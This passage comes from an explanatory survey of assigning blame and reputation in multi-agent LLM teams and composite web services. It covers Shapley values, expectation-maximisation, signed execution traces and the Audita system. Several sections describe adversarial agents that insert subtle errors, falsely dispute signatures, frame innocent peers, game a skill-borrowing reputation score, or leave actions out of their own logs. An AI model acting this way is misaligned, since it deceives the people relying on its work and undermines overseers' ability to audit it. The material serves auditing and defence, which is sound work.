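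Other methods can blame agents for more than the team lost. In a second simulation, four agents all made the wrong choice, and the researchers varied how many of them would have had to choose differently to put things right. They compared the Shapley value with three alternatives. Marginal contribution is the improvement an agent could have achieved by changing alone. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every group of partners equal weight. Average participation, the researchers' own method, takes each group's avoidable loss, divides it equally among the members that matter and averages over all groups. Their definitions give these totals, as a percentage of the actual loss:

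| Agents that had to change | Marginal contribution | Banzhaf index | Average participation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 400% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 0% | 150% | 73% | 100% |
| Three | 0% | 150% | 33% | 100% |
| Four | 0% | 50% | 7% | 100% |

Marginal contribution assigns the full loss to each of the four agents if any one of them could have prevented it, but assigns no blame if preventing it required two or more to change. Average participation never assigns more blame than the loss, and it meets a weaker version of the fourth demand. In the Reviewer example, it would lower the Reviewer's blame from 0.083 to 0.033 when the Reviewer checks. But it leaves much of the loss unassigned, especially where success depends on close coordination.

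The researchers also tested what happens when the scorer doesn't know exactly how the agents behave. Calculating Shapley values from a best guess typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Their remedy is to assign each agent the lowest blame compatible with what is known. It is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. If A's error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%, its blame in the flawless comparison could range from 0.017 to 0.066, and this rule assigns 0.017. The rule protects A, but it is equally lenient towards a careless agent with little on record.

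### Ratings for combined web services

Researchers applied the Shapley value to reputation systems well before language-model agents. A composite web service combines services from several providers, as a travel site might combine flights, hotels and payments, and the user rates only the whole. Liu, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Shapley value based impression propagation for reputation management in web service composition*, used the Shapley value to pass that rating on to the components. They wanted to prevent contamination, in which a component gains or loses reputation because of how the others perform.

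An exact calculation requires the value of every possible group, and a service with 20 components has about a million groups. Later work cut the growth in computing time from exponential to quadratic, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the time. Such a saving is possible only if the joint result has some known structure. In the pipeline with A, B and C, for example, an agent's blame is its error rate multiplied by the average of 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other agents that err in the same run. With 20 agents, calculating one agent's blame takes a few hundred steps.

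Fast computation alone doesn't provide the fairness that Liu and colleagues wanted. The three shares of 0.21 are exact Shapley values, yet they penalize A for C's mistakes. The scorer also needs information that tells the components apart. Zhang (2018), in *Fairness Guaranteed Rating Decomposition in Service-oriented Reputation Systems*, deals with services whose internal structure is hidden. The method uses a statistical model to estimate each component's reputation and responsibility from the overall ratings, then applies the Shapley value. The estimation is the hard part, and it still can't separate components that always appear together.

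### Interacting steps

The Shapley value is most useful when two mistakes cause a failure only together. Shah tested this on a simulated process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Redrawing either step produces the wrong choice 30% of the time.

If both steps went wrong and Shah redraws only one of them, the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%, a drop of 0.70. Adding the separate drops for the two steps gives 1.40, but redrawing both lowers the failure rate only to 9%, a drop of 0.91. The Shapley value gives each step half of that 0.91, or 0.455. Shah's estimates from random samples were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps, and close to zero for a third step that had no influence. The three estimates summed to 0.909.

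In this kind of sampling, the contributions within each order always add up to the difference in value between the full team and the empty one, even if the division between steps is wrong. The match between 0.909 and 0.91 is therefore weak evidence that the individual estimates are right. Those two estimates are a better test, and both are close to the true value of 0.455.

The reference behaviour here is another attempt by the same agent, so the method still misses mistakes that an agent makes every time.

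### Credit in teams of language models

A failed run has a result of 0, so there is no credit to divide. The formula would still produce shares, but they would have to sum to zero, and an agent that tried to repair the damage might receive a negative one. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the Shapley value only to successful runs. For failures, they look for the first harmful message and still reward later attempts at repair. Their proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments. Reputations based on it would still be partly contaminated, because an agent with weak partners has fewer successes to share in.

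Under the Shapley value, two agents that can each do the whole job get half the credit each, because each comes first in half of the possible joining orders. A redundant copy thus takes half of the original's credit, which is one reason why an agent can gain by splitting its identity. By contrast, if the calculation only removes one agent from the full team, the argument that an agent gains almost nothing by duplicating another's work holds.

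*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a method for training a planner together with the workers it assigns subtasks to. After each run, the planner answers again with one worker's contribution hidden. The worker's credit is +1 if the answer was right only with its help, −1 if it was right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The training reward combines this credit with the team's success and correct tool use.

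With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.6 points over four benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best competing method, which rewarded every agent for the joint result. The share of harmful worker calls fell from 5.5% to 4.4%. Computing the credits roughly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch.

These results support using individual credit as a training signal more than they support using it as a reputation score. Despite its name, SHARP's credit isn't a full Shapley value, because it removes workers only from the complete team and never from smaller groups. Even after training, more than four fifths of worker calls made no difference to the answer. A worker could do its job perfectly and get no credit because the planner would have been right anyway. The planner's credit is an average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, so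 this part of its reward doesn't fall when it sends a subtask to a worker that does harm.

An error in the grading also distorts the credit. One question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet, and the planner gave that answer. The benchmark's answer was "Democratic-Republican", which the planner gave when the worker's report was hidden, so the worker counted as harmful.

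*Reading the shares from a single trace.* Removing an agent changes what later agents read and do, so every removal requires another run. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model takes each element of the final answer that earned points and traces it back to the earlier statements that support it.
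2. The method finds the smallest groups of agents whose statements were enough to support that element.
3. It divides the points for the element among those agents by the Shapley formula.

If agent B finds the key evidence, agent C rewords it, and agent E writes the answer directly from B's version, the Shapley value gives B and E half the credit each and C none.

The researchers compared this method with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, each answered by three agents. Its average rank correlation with the exact values was 0.81, where 1 means the same order. Removing one agent at a time reached 0.58, and asking a language model for an overall judgement reached 0.48. The new method used about 14 model calls per question instead of 96. However, the three agents worked on separate parts of each question, the easy case where the theory predicts agreement. The researchers also left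 out scoring criteria on which the grading model contradicted itself.

In four more complex workflows, Jiang and colleagues corrupted each agent's output and measured how far the team's score fell. The Shapley shares had a rank correlation of 0.87 with these drops when the corruption was moderate or strong, and 0.61 when it was weak. The exceptions matter for reputation because some agents contributed little to the answer but could still bring down the whole team. A small share of the credit therefore doesn't mean that an agent is safe to ignore. They also acknowledge that the graph of supporting statements depends on a language model's judgement and that there may be no single correct graph.

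Agents can also negotiate the division themselves. In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), they estimate their own contributions and then bargain over payments. In the simplest example, one agent spends 1 point to pull a lever so that another can gain 10. The Shapley value splits the net gain of 9 equally, so the second agent should pay the first 5.5, leaving each with 4.5. In a simulated software company, agreement between the negotiated shares and measured contributions was mixed. For one small program, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25% of the reward, though their measured contributions were 5–12% and 31–47% respectively.

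### Too many groups, and groups that never work together

A team of three has eight possible groups, including the empty one, but a team of ten has 1,024, and each group needs repeated runs. Evaluators usually sample random orders instead of going through them all, and Yang and colleagues estimate that a few hundred orders are enough to rank agents reliably.

Ranking the agents takes fewer runs than measuring each one's blame precisely. With 200 random orders and one run per group, A's blame of 0.0415 in the flawless comparison would have a standard error of about 0.036. C, at 0.285, would clearly come out worst, but the scorer couldn't tell whether A deserved any blame. Reducing A's standard error to 0.005 would take around 10,500 orders, or more than 30,000 runs. Another practical problem with the flawless comparison is that someone has to supply the flawless work.

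Many of the groups would also never exist in practice. The formula gives equal weight to every group size, so in a team of ten, a tenth of an agent's score depends on what it achieves alone. A Reviewer with nothing to review might stop or write the whole report itself. Its score would partly reflect how the software handles missing input, which doesn't matter to a client who will only use the complete team.

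Knowing a group's members may not be enough to determine its result. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same agents can produce different results in a different order or with different rules for passing on messages. Game theorists have developed versions of the Shapley value that account for limits on who can cooperate with whom. Roger Myerson's version, for example, uses a graph of the possible links. The graph rules out some unrealistic groups, but the scorer then has to justify it as well as the reference behaviour.

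### Failures that are nobody's fault

Efficiency is attractive when dividing a profit, because someone should receive the money, but it is harder to defend when dividing blame. None of the shopping agents described earlier made an error, yet if a scorer divided the harm they did, symmetry would give each agent an equal share of the blame.

The same problem can arise in an ordinary pipeline. Suppose that 10% of the tasks given to A, B and C are impossible, perhaps because the only source is offline. The team now fails in 43% of runs. A scorer who assumes that flawless agents would never fail divides all 43 points among the three, and A's blame is 0.071. If the scorer instead sets aside the 10 points that even a flawless team would lose, A's blame is 0.037. The mistaken assumption nearly doubles A's blame, while C's rises only from 0.257 to 0.290.

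A third option treats the task as a fourth team member that "errs" 10% of the time. The Shapley value then assigns 0.081 to the task, 0.040 each to A and B, and 0.271 to C. The task gets less than 0.10 because the agents also make mistakes on some of the impossible tasks and share the blame for those runs. To use this option or to set the failures aside, the scorer must know how many tasks were impossible, and the operator of a careless agent has an incentive to exaggerate that number.

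## How should one joint result change each agent's score?

A failed run should lower each agent's score according to the probability that the agent made a mistake during the run. The scorer should keep the run on file, because later runs may change that probability. Lowering every score equally is simpler, but it makes good and bad agents look alike. Relying on earlier scores, another simpler rule, can preserve an early misjudgement indefinitely.

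### Passing one rating on to many services

Researchers studied this problem in composite web services, where customers rate only the whole service and the operator has to pass that rating on to the components. In *Reputation Management for Composite Services in Service-Oriented Systems* (2011), Nepal, Malik and Bouguettaya aimed to do this without any component gaining or losing reputation because of its peers.

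Copying the customer's rating to every component fails that test. da Silva and Zisman (2013), in *Decomposing Ratings in Service Compositions*, simulated 25 ratings of a pair of services that began with trust values of 0.7 and 0.3. They compared copying with their own rule, which gives a higher rating to a service whose past trust was higher than its partners'. The rule then adds up to one point out of ten if the service was faster than its provider promised, or subtracts up to one point if it was slower.

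| Customers' ratings (out of 10) | Final trust after copying | Final trust under da Silva and Zisman's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | 0.14 and 0.12 | 0.20 and 0.09 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 0.39 and 0.36 | 0.53 and 0.23 |
| 5 to 7.5 | 0.59 and 0.57 | 0.86 and 0.37 |
| 7.5 to 10 | 0.85 and 0.82 | 0.98 and 0.61 |

Copying almost erased the difference between the services. The other rule kept the difference, but mainly by preserving the starting values. The better service started with 2.3 times the other's trust and ended with 2.2 to 2.3 times as much, except in the last row, where ratings hit their ceiling. If the operator had swapped the two starting values by mistake, the rule would have preserved that error too.

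Nepal and colleagues' method also weights components by their contribution. Slides from HPI, a German computing institute, illustrate this with an online shop in which payment has a weight of 1.0, shipping 0.9 and customer feedback 0.1. Hang, Kalia and Singh (2012) point out in *Behind the Curtain* that someone has to set these weights beforehand. A weight also reflects how much a component usually matters, so payment's score could fall the most after a failure even if payment worked perfectly.

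Measuring how each component performed in the run helps decide how much the joint result should change its score. *Towards fair reputation propagation from a composite service to its component services* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2010) combined such measurements with each component's reputation trend. But the same lapse can matter more in one component than in another, as the same group showed in *CRP* (2012). In their example, a travel site must finish within 1,900 milliseconds. It makes three bookings at the same time, one of which normally takes 700 milliseconds and another 200. If both are 200 milliseconds late, the site misses its deadline, but only because of the slow booking. The fast one finishes after 400 milliseconds, while the site is still waiting for the slow one.

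*CRP* weights each component's measured performance by its position in the workflow and by how easily another service could replace it. Some contamination remains because the components' shares must add up to the rating of the whole. Suppose the whole receives −0.30, three components have equal weights, and one of them accounts for the entire shortfall. If the method works as intended, that component gets about −0.17 and the other two get about −0.07 each, although they did exactly what they had promised.

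In the researchers' simulations, components in important positions also received larger rewards and penalties than others with the same performance. That may be a reasonable way to divide a bonus, but it would mislead a client trying to predict how an agent will do in a different job.

### When members of a group blame each other

If nobody can measure the components separately, each provider has a reason to blame the others. In a short AAMAS conference paper, *Trust Management for Composite Services in Distributed Multi-agent Systems with Indirect Ratings*, Nguyen and Bai (2016) proposed using evidence from earlier groups to decide who was at fault.

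Their method first calculates an expected rating e for each member from the ratings of groups it has worked in. Results with frequent partners count for more. It also calculates a similarity s, between 0 and 1, which measures how closely those earlier groups resemble the present one. If the present group's rating is g, the member receives

e − (1 − s)·(e − g) if the group did worse than e

e + s·(g − e) if it did as well or better

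Suppose s is 0.75. A member with an expected rating of 0.8 in a group rated 0.4 receives 0.7, so it loses 0.1. A member with an expected rating of 0.4 in a group rated 0.8 also receives 0.7, so it gains 0.3. Ratings in familiar groups therefore rise three times as fast as they fall. This limits how much an unlucky run lowers a good agent's rating, but it also helps keep a poor agent's rating high after a few lucky runs.

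Nguyen and Bai found that their method kept reputations relatively high and stable, which they counted as a success because members would be more satisfied. A client would care more about whether the ratings were accurate. In their experiments, Nguyen and Bai assumed that members report their histories honestly and don't collude.

A newcomer has no history, so it receives the group's rating, which in the first case would be 0.4 instead of 0.7. It therefore bears the full effect of its partners' mistakes.

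### Counting part of a failure

A common way to score an agent alone comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. The scorer counts successes and failures, and adds one imaginary observation of each so that a new agent starts at 0.5:

score = (successes + 1) / (runs + 2)

Suppose A, B and C have worked together ten times, with six successes and four failures. If every failure counts fully against every member, each scores 7/12, or 0.58. But the probability that A erred in a failed run is only 14%, so the scorer can count each failed run as 0.14 of a failure and 0.86 of a success for A. This gives A about 9.5 successes and 0.5 failures, and a score of 0.87. B also scores 0.87. C scores 0.65, because the probability that it erred in a failed run is 81%.

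The same rule can use evidence from a log. If a check shows that A's output was correct in one of the failed runs, A's share of that failure drops to zero. An attribution method that is right two thirds of the time should also supply a probability, since its answer is wrong too often to be recorded as certain.

### Earlier scores decide who gets the blame

The 14% depends on the error rates that the scorer assumes, and in practice those come from earlier scores. Suppose an established agent and a newcomer are each right 90% of the time and always work together. The scorer starts by assuming that the established agent errs in 5% of runs and the newcomer in 30%. After every failure, the newcomer gets six times as much blame, so the next estimates have the same six-to-one ratio. The estimates settle at about 3% and 17%, although both agents err 10% of the time. More runs don't correct the estimates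 when two agents always work together.

Systems built for language models have similar loops. In *DRF* (2025), an agent's score for a task depends on coefficients derived from the reputations of the other agents taking part. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, divide the reward for a team's answer according to each agent's contribution and multiply the result into its existing score:

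new score = old score × (1 + η·contribution·reward)

Here η sets how fast scores change, and the reward runs from −1 for a misleading answer to +1 for a good one. If each good answer raises an agent's score by 5% of its current value, an agent at 0.4 needs five good answers to get back to 0.5, but an agent at 0.1 needs 33. The system also gives low-scoring agents less weight in the final answer, so they may have less opportunity to contribute.

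Such scores can still be useful. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five in which three agents deliberately inserted subtle errors. On a set of school mathematics problems, using the scores raised the accuracy of teams of Qwen2.5 models from 65% to 75.5%. Every agent started with a score of 0.5, so no honest agent had to overcome an earlier reputation.

Forgetting old results weakens the effect of an early mistake. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a moving average, in which each new result replaces a fixed share of the old score. If that share is 10%, a wrongly recorded failure lowers the score by 0.10 at first, and 0.035 of that drop remains after ten more tasks. But correctly recorded results fade just as fast, so the score of an agent that is right 95% of the time would keep fluctuating by about 0.05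 through chance alone, however long the agent had worked.

### Going back over old runs

A better remedy is to divide the blame for old failures again whenever the estimates change. Statisticians call the usual procedure expectation-maximisation:

1. Start with a guess at each agent's error rate.
2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each agent erred in each failed run.
3. Add up these probabilities for each agent and divide by its number of runs, which gives a new error rate.
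4. Repeat the second and third steps until the rates stop changing.

The table applies this to the long log in which A, B and C worked in pairs. The starting guess is that all three err equally often.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 18.6% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 28.2% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 29.9% |
| True rate | 5% | 5% | 30% |

After one round, A's score still includes much of the blame for C's failures. A scorer who stopped there and discarded the log could never remove it. Further rounds require a record of who took part in each run and how it ended, which takes little storage.

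The procedure can't distinguish between agents that always work together, and it still assumes that errors are independent and that one mistake ruins a run. The starting guess also matters if it sets an agent's error rate to exactly zero, because that agent then never receives any blame and its estimate stays at zero whatever the results.

Hang and colleagues applied expectation-maximisation to web services. Their model assumes that each rating reflects only one component, which is not identified. This assumption suits a site that buys each ticket from one of two airlines, and the method worked well in simulations of that kind. It did worse when both services affected every result, as agents in a pipeline do. Observing a component's own result half of the time brought the error below 15% in all the arrangements tested, though each involved only two simulated services.

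The method can also miss changes that offset each other. If a good airline becomes slow while a slow one improves, customers' overall ratings may stay the same. Hang and colleagues limit the calculation to recent results. A shorter window helped when a service suddenly got worse, but made little difference when a service's quality varied at random.

Engineers face the same problem when a machine breaks down and nobody knows which part failed. *Estimation of component reliability from superposed renewal processes* (2018) gives an example with 16 components and three failures, which have 16³, or 4,096, possible explanations. Expectation-maximisation weights them all by probability instead of choosing one.

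When the causes of only some failures are known, assuming that the rest follow the same pattern can overstate the blame for agents whose failures are easier to trace. *Reliability of components of coherent systems* (2017) notes that earlier studies assumed the cause was equally likely to stay hidden whichever component failed. This may not be true of agents. Suppose A and C each cause 50 failures, and logs reveal the cause of 90% of A's but only 30% of C's. A then accounts for 45 of the 60 explained failures. A scorer who divides the other 40 in the same proportion blames A for 75 failures and C for 25, only because A's logs were clearer.

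### One score or one for each skill

An agent can be reliable at one kind of work and poor at another. *TrustFlow* gives this as a reason to replace the single score with a separate score for each topic.

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, measured how much choosing agents by skill could improve results, using published runs of 14 agents in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps. They sorted 168 tasks into seven skills by the main app involved. Always choosing the agent with the best overall record gave an average result of 0.743, and choosing the best agent for each app gave 0.784. The best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments or music.

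Part of this gain may be luck. Xia and Wang chose the agents and calculated the averages from the same runs, so choosing separately for each app could not have given a worse result. The gain was only 0.01 on a harder set of tasks. Xia and Wang expect the gain to grow as marketplaces fill with more specialised agents, which seems plausible but needs testing.

Separate scores also leave less evidence for each one. Xia and Wang therefore let an agent's record in related skills count at a reduced weight β. With one related skill, the score for phone tasks is

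(phone runs × phone average + β × other runs × other average) / (phone runs + β × other runs)

In simulations with very different agents and only one run per skill, this reduced the loss caused by choosing the wrong agent from 0.176 to 0.107. With plenty of evidence for each skill, it made almost no difference.

A serious weakness of the formula is that it can give a less experienced agent a better score. With β = 0.1, an agent that succeeded in all 24 of its note-taking tasks and one of its two phone tasks gets a phone score of (1 + 2.4)/(2 + 2.4), or 0.77. If it had never tried a phone task, its score would be 2.4/2.4, or 1.00. An agent with a single note-taking success and no other runs would also score 1.00, because β and the number of runs cancel out.

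Xia and Wang showed that an attacker could exploit this on the AppWorld data. An agent with a perfect note-taking record and no ability at phone tasks won the phone work, and the loss rose from 0 to 0.94. Limiting the number of note-taking runs that counted did not help. Refusing to borrow note-taking results for agents with no phone runs stopped the attack, but an attacker could get round this rule by deliberately failing one phone task and completing 64 note-taking tasks. With two or more failed phone tasks, even 64 note-taking successes were not enough to win the phone work.

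Adding the two imaginary observations from the Beta score would also weaken the attack. One borrowed success would give a phone score of 0.52 and 24 would give 0.77, so the score would again depend on the amount of evidence.

Borrowing can spread a partner's failures in the same way. Suppose A succeeded at both of its writing tasks, and 63% of its 24 research runs with B and C succeeded. With β = 0.1, A's writing score falls from 1.00 to 0.80, mostly because of C's mistakes in a different kind of work. A scorer should therefore divide the blame for joint runs before borrowing from them. The AppWorld agents worked alone on tasks that a program could check, so Xia and Wang did not face this problem.

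Even a skill-specific record may not predict an agent's performance on its next task. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines an agent's record with an assessment of its current answer. On mathematics problems without attackers, this gave 66.75% accuracy, 7.5 percentage points above the best method it was compared with, but results on other tasks were mixed. The answers were easy to compare because all the agents answered the same question, unlike agents in a pipeline, which do different jobs.

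### Ranges, and results that should change nothing

A single number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. With six successes in ten runs, the Beta method puts an agent's reliability between 0.35 and 0.80 with 90% probability. With 60 successes in 100 runs, the range narrows to 0.52–0.68.

For joint work, this range doesn't include the uncertainty about who was at fault. A may have erred in none of the four failed runs or in all of them, so its score could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.92. A range can be enough for a decision even when nobody can tell who was at fault. If A and B always work together and succeed 90.25% of the time, each is at least 90.25% reliable, so a delegator who requires 0.8 can accept A. If the range is 0.58 to 0.92, the delegator would do better to give A a trial task than to rely on the midpoint.

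TrueSkill, which Microsoft uses to rank players of online games, records each player's average skill and the uncertainty about it. After a team loses, the averages of the players with the highest uncertainty fall most. If a newcomer's uncertainty is five times a teammate's, the newcomer's average falls 25 times as far. Newcomers thus take most of the blame, but they also gain most from a win, and others can see from the high uncertainty that the score is a rough estimate.

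TrueSkill would need changes before it could rate a pipeline. *Extensions of the TrueSkill Rating System* explains that TrueSkill treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, so a strong player can make up for a weak one. A newer version, TrueSkill 2, also uses players' individual scores and learns a new player's skill much faster.

Some joint results should not change an agent's score. Hang and colleagues recommend leaving a component's score unchanged when it had almost no influence on the outcome, because the outcome then provides almost no evidence about it. The same applies when an outage made the task impossible for any agent.

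A dispute between two agents is a less obvious case. Laws and colleagues consider an agent that rejects a message, claiming that its digital signature, which should prove who sent it, is invalid. An auditor can't tell whether the sender made a faulty message or the receiver is lying, so it records the dispute against the pair. If a dishonest agent has two disputes with each of ten partners, it appears in 20 disputes and each partner in only two. The scorer can then lower the dishonest agent's score with some confidence. After a single dispute, or if the two agents never work with anyone else, the scorer has no reason to lower one score more than the other.

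## What records protect an agent that did its part correctly?

An agent that did its part correctly needs a record of what it received as well as what it produced. The record must also show who wrote each message, the order of the messages and whether any are missing. If only the agent's operator wrote the record, a client has little reason to believe it.

Suppose C is a Researcher whose source gives a 2% rise in sales. C tells A, the Writer, that sales rose by 12%, and A puts 12% in its report. When the client complains, A's operator has to show that the mistake was already in the material A received.

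| Missing from the record | What the client could still suspect |
|---|---|
| A's input | A invented the 12% |
| Proof of authorship | A's operator wrote the message that seems to come from C |
| The order of messages | C sent a correction before A wrote the report |
| Proof of completeness | Someone deleted the correction |

Missing inputs also make it harder to find the faulty step, as the TraceElephant results showed. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) gives a formal version of these requirements. For each action that matters, an entry must link the agent's identity, its inputs and outputs, and the action's position in the sequence. If anyone, including the operator, later changes any of these, a check should reveal which entry is wrong.

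An auditor may also need to know an action's context. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The email could be the end of a normal task or a second attempt to get around a company rule, and the log entry for the email alone doesn't show which.

### How signatures and hash chains establish authorship and order

Laws and colleagues designed a "verified execution trace" for chains in which each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to an agent of its choice. The trace relies on standard hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a message into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the message produces a different fingerprint. A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

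1. The user writes the task, adds an identification number, a deadline and a list of permitted agents, and signs it.
2. Each agent writes a message with its result, the remaining work, the time, the step number, the sender and the receiver. It includes the hash of the message it received, signs the new message and sends the whole trace on.
3. The receiver checks the signatures and hashes, the user's conditions, the step number and the deadline. It also checks that it has not already accepted the same step, and rejects the message if anything is wrong.
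4. The last agent returns the result and the complete trace to the user, who can give them to an auditor.

In the example, C cannot later claim to have sent 2%. C signed the message with 12%, and a message with 2% would not match the hash in A's message. A could not have changed the figure because it doesn't have C's key. If C signs a second version of the same step, the two versions prove that C broke the protocol, since an honest agent signs only one.

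The checks take milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the language models' running time. Laws and colleagues therefore recommend that every agent check the whole trace, not just the latest message.

The trace covers only messages between agents. If A also found the original source through its own web search, A had a chance to notice the mistake, but the trace would show that search only if A mentioned it in a message.

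### One agent, two agents or an opinion

When the auditor finds a problem, it produces a blame set, meant to be the smallest group of agents that must contain the one at fault. Three kinds of evidence can support a blame set.

When a signed message breaks a rule, the blame set contains only the agent that signed it. For example, if an agent changes the user's deadline, the altered message carries that agent's signature, and the proof is as strong as the signature.

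*Two agents disagree about a message.* If the receiver rejects a message because of its signature, the blame set contains both the sender and the receiver. If a deadline is missed, the auditor asks every agent for the longest trace it has seen, then blames both the last sender in that trace and the agent that should have acted next.

*The messages are valid but the content is suspicious.* Cryptographic checks can't detect a false sales figure, so a language model reads the trace and identifies one agent to blame. This blame set also has one member, but it rests on an opinion rather than a proven violation, so it should not count in full.

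Disputes with many different partners eventually expose a dishonest agent. If a dishonest agent, C, has one dispute with each of ten partners, C gets ten marks on its record and each partner gets one. But if a single honest agent handles all of C's traffic, both agents get ten marks.

Dividing disputes by the number of exchanges helps if the honest agent also works with others. If every exchange with C ends in a dispute, and these are ten of the honest agent's 100 exchanges, its dispute rate is 10%, while C's is 100%. If it deals only with C, the two rates are equal. C could also behave well with everyone except one rival, and both agents' marks would then look the same.

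The rule that one of the two must be at fault assumes that messages between honest agents always arrive on time. If the network fails, both agents in the blame set may be innocent.

### What the 98% result measures

Laws and colleagues tested 13 kinds of attack on teams of four agents, using 20 tasks with five trials each. On average, the blame set contained the malicious agent in 98% of cases. But for four kinds of attack, it always contained an innocent agent too, because the checks had found a problem between two agents. Counting those sets as half right lowers the average to 83%.

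The result also varied with the attack. When the malicious agent passed a false intermediate result to the next agent, as in the sales example, the language model named the right agent in 83% of cases and an innocent one in the other 17%. With a different prompt, adapted from the Who&When benchmark, it named the right agent in only 49% of these cases.

The protocol assumes that malicious agents do not collude, that users are honest and that the auditor is trustworthy. The language model's prompt also stated that exactly one agent was an adversary and required the model to name one even if none looked malicious. Every test case contained exactly one adversary, which gave the model an advantage it would often lack in practice, because many real failures are honest mistakes. If users submitted 100 failed tasks and only 20 involved an attack, the auditor would still accuse an agent in all 100,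 and at least 80 of those accusations would be false.

### A valid log can be incomplete

Signatures and hashes protect the entries that someone wrote down. They don't show that the writer recorded everything.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented company whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed log lists three emails to outside addresses and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The right verdict is "undecidable" until another record shows who sent the fourth email.

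Most agents' records are open to this doubt. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness, the software that runs the agent, wrote the record. People and language models who read such records could name the fault in up to nine runs out of ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the researchers' alterations. Zhao reports that a hash chain over the harness's own log revealed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all of them.

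PeerReview, a 2007 system for ordinary computer networks, fills this gap by making both sides of every exchange keep evidence. As *CFT-Forensics* (2023) describes it, the sender signs the message, the receiver sends back its own signature, and both log a copy. If C later removes the message about sales from its log, A still has C's signature. Likewise, the receipt A gets from the next agent shows what A delivered.

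In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that tools and services sign a receipt for each request they receive from an agent, so the agent's operator can't hide a request by leaving it out of the log. This works only for services that agree to issue receipts.

A's own signature is much less useful to A than C's signature. Reid and colleagues point out that signing a record only commits the signer to that account of the action and does not prove that the action happened.

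Clearing an agent of blame in one run is also easier than proving that it always behaves well. A few matching records from different writers may be enough to clear it. In Zhao's example, the agent's log and the records from the permission server and the mail gateway all list the same recipient and attachment for one email, which shows that this email followed the company's policy. A single proven violation would refute the claim that *every* email followed the policy, but to support that claim, an auditor needs a record that would have revealed any violation.

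Missing evidence doesn't establish guilt either. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) notes that when a participant in PeerReview doesn't answer an auditor, the auditor can't tell whether the participant is faulty. Such a participant can remain under suspicion forever. A reputation system could show a missing answer as wider uncertainty instead of recording a failure.

### Audita separates involvement from culpability

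A complete trace shows that A passed on a false figure, but not whether A should lose reputation for it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) addresses this question with a system for teams of AI agents and robots.

Every message in Audita has an author, content, a signature and a statement of the effect it should have. It also cites the earlier messages it relies on, so A's report would cite C's message, showing where the 12% came from. Receivers sign receipts. The recorder publishes one hash covering all recent messages at regular intervals, which makes later changes and deletions detectable.

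After a failure, the analysis has three steps:

1. It sets aside messages that fail a check, and lists those that other records mention but that have disappeared.
2. It discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome, such as a command to a robot that was locked at the time.
3. It re-runs the task with the remaining messages changed, looks for the smallest changes that would have prevented the failure, and gives each agent a degree of responsibility, the measure that falls as more things would have had to change.

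The system labels an agent a "conduit" if the agent accurately passed on bad content. It then reports four separate findings, borrowed from negligence law: whether the agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether it was part of the cause, and what harm resulted. An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and was part of the cause.

The table applies this to the sales report. B is a Reviewer that skipped its check, and D is an agent that should have saved a copy of the source. In every row, the harm is a report with a false figure.

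| Agent | Duty | Breach | Part of the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Report figures as the source gives them | Yes | Yes | Culpable |
| A | Use C's figures accurately | No | Yes | Involved, as a conduit |
| B | Compare figures with the source | Yes | Yes | Culpable |
| D | Save a copy of the source | Yes | No | In breach, but not to blame for this failure |

A score based only on causes would fall for A and stay the same for D, although A followed its rules and D did not.

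Du and Chen's central result is that other agents can make a compliant agent part of the cause of a failure but cannot make it culpable. An agent is found culpable only if there is a breach in its own signed messages or it failed to send a required one, judged against what it had received. Another agent's accusation cannot replace that evidence. Du and Chen acknowledge that the result follows from how they built their system, Audita. It also held in 600 simulated incidents in which insiders with valid keys tried to frame a compliant agent. The insiders always made the agent a cause of the failure, but Audita never found it culpable and identified the attacker each time.

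How well records protect an agent depends on the duties it was assigned, so operators and clients should agree on those duties before the work starts. When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the causes fixed, the culpability verdict changed in about 70% of cases.

Deleted evidence makes Audita's verdict less precise. Suppose two agents each gave a command that was enough to cause an accident, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If someone deletes the second command, the first agent's degree becomes a range from 1/2 to 1. A scorer who uses the lower end doesn't penalize that agent for the missing evidence. In 450 deletion tests, the range always contained the true value. Forged messages had no effect because they failed the signature check. When the same forgeries were added to an unsigned copy of the record, an innocent agent was blamed in all 450 tests.

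### How well Audita performs

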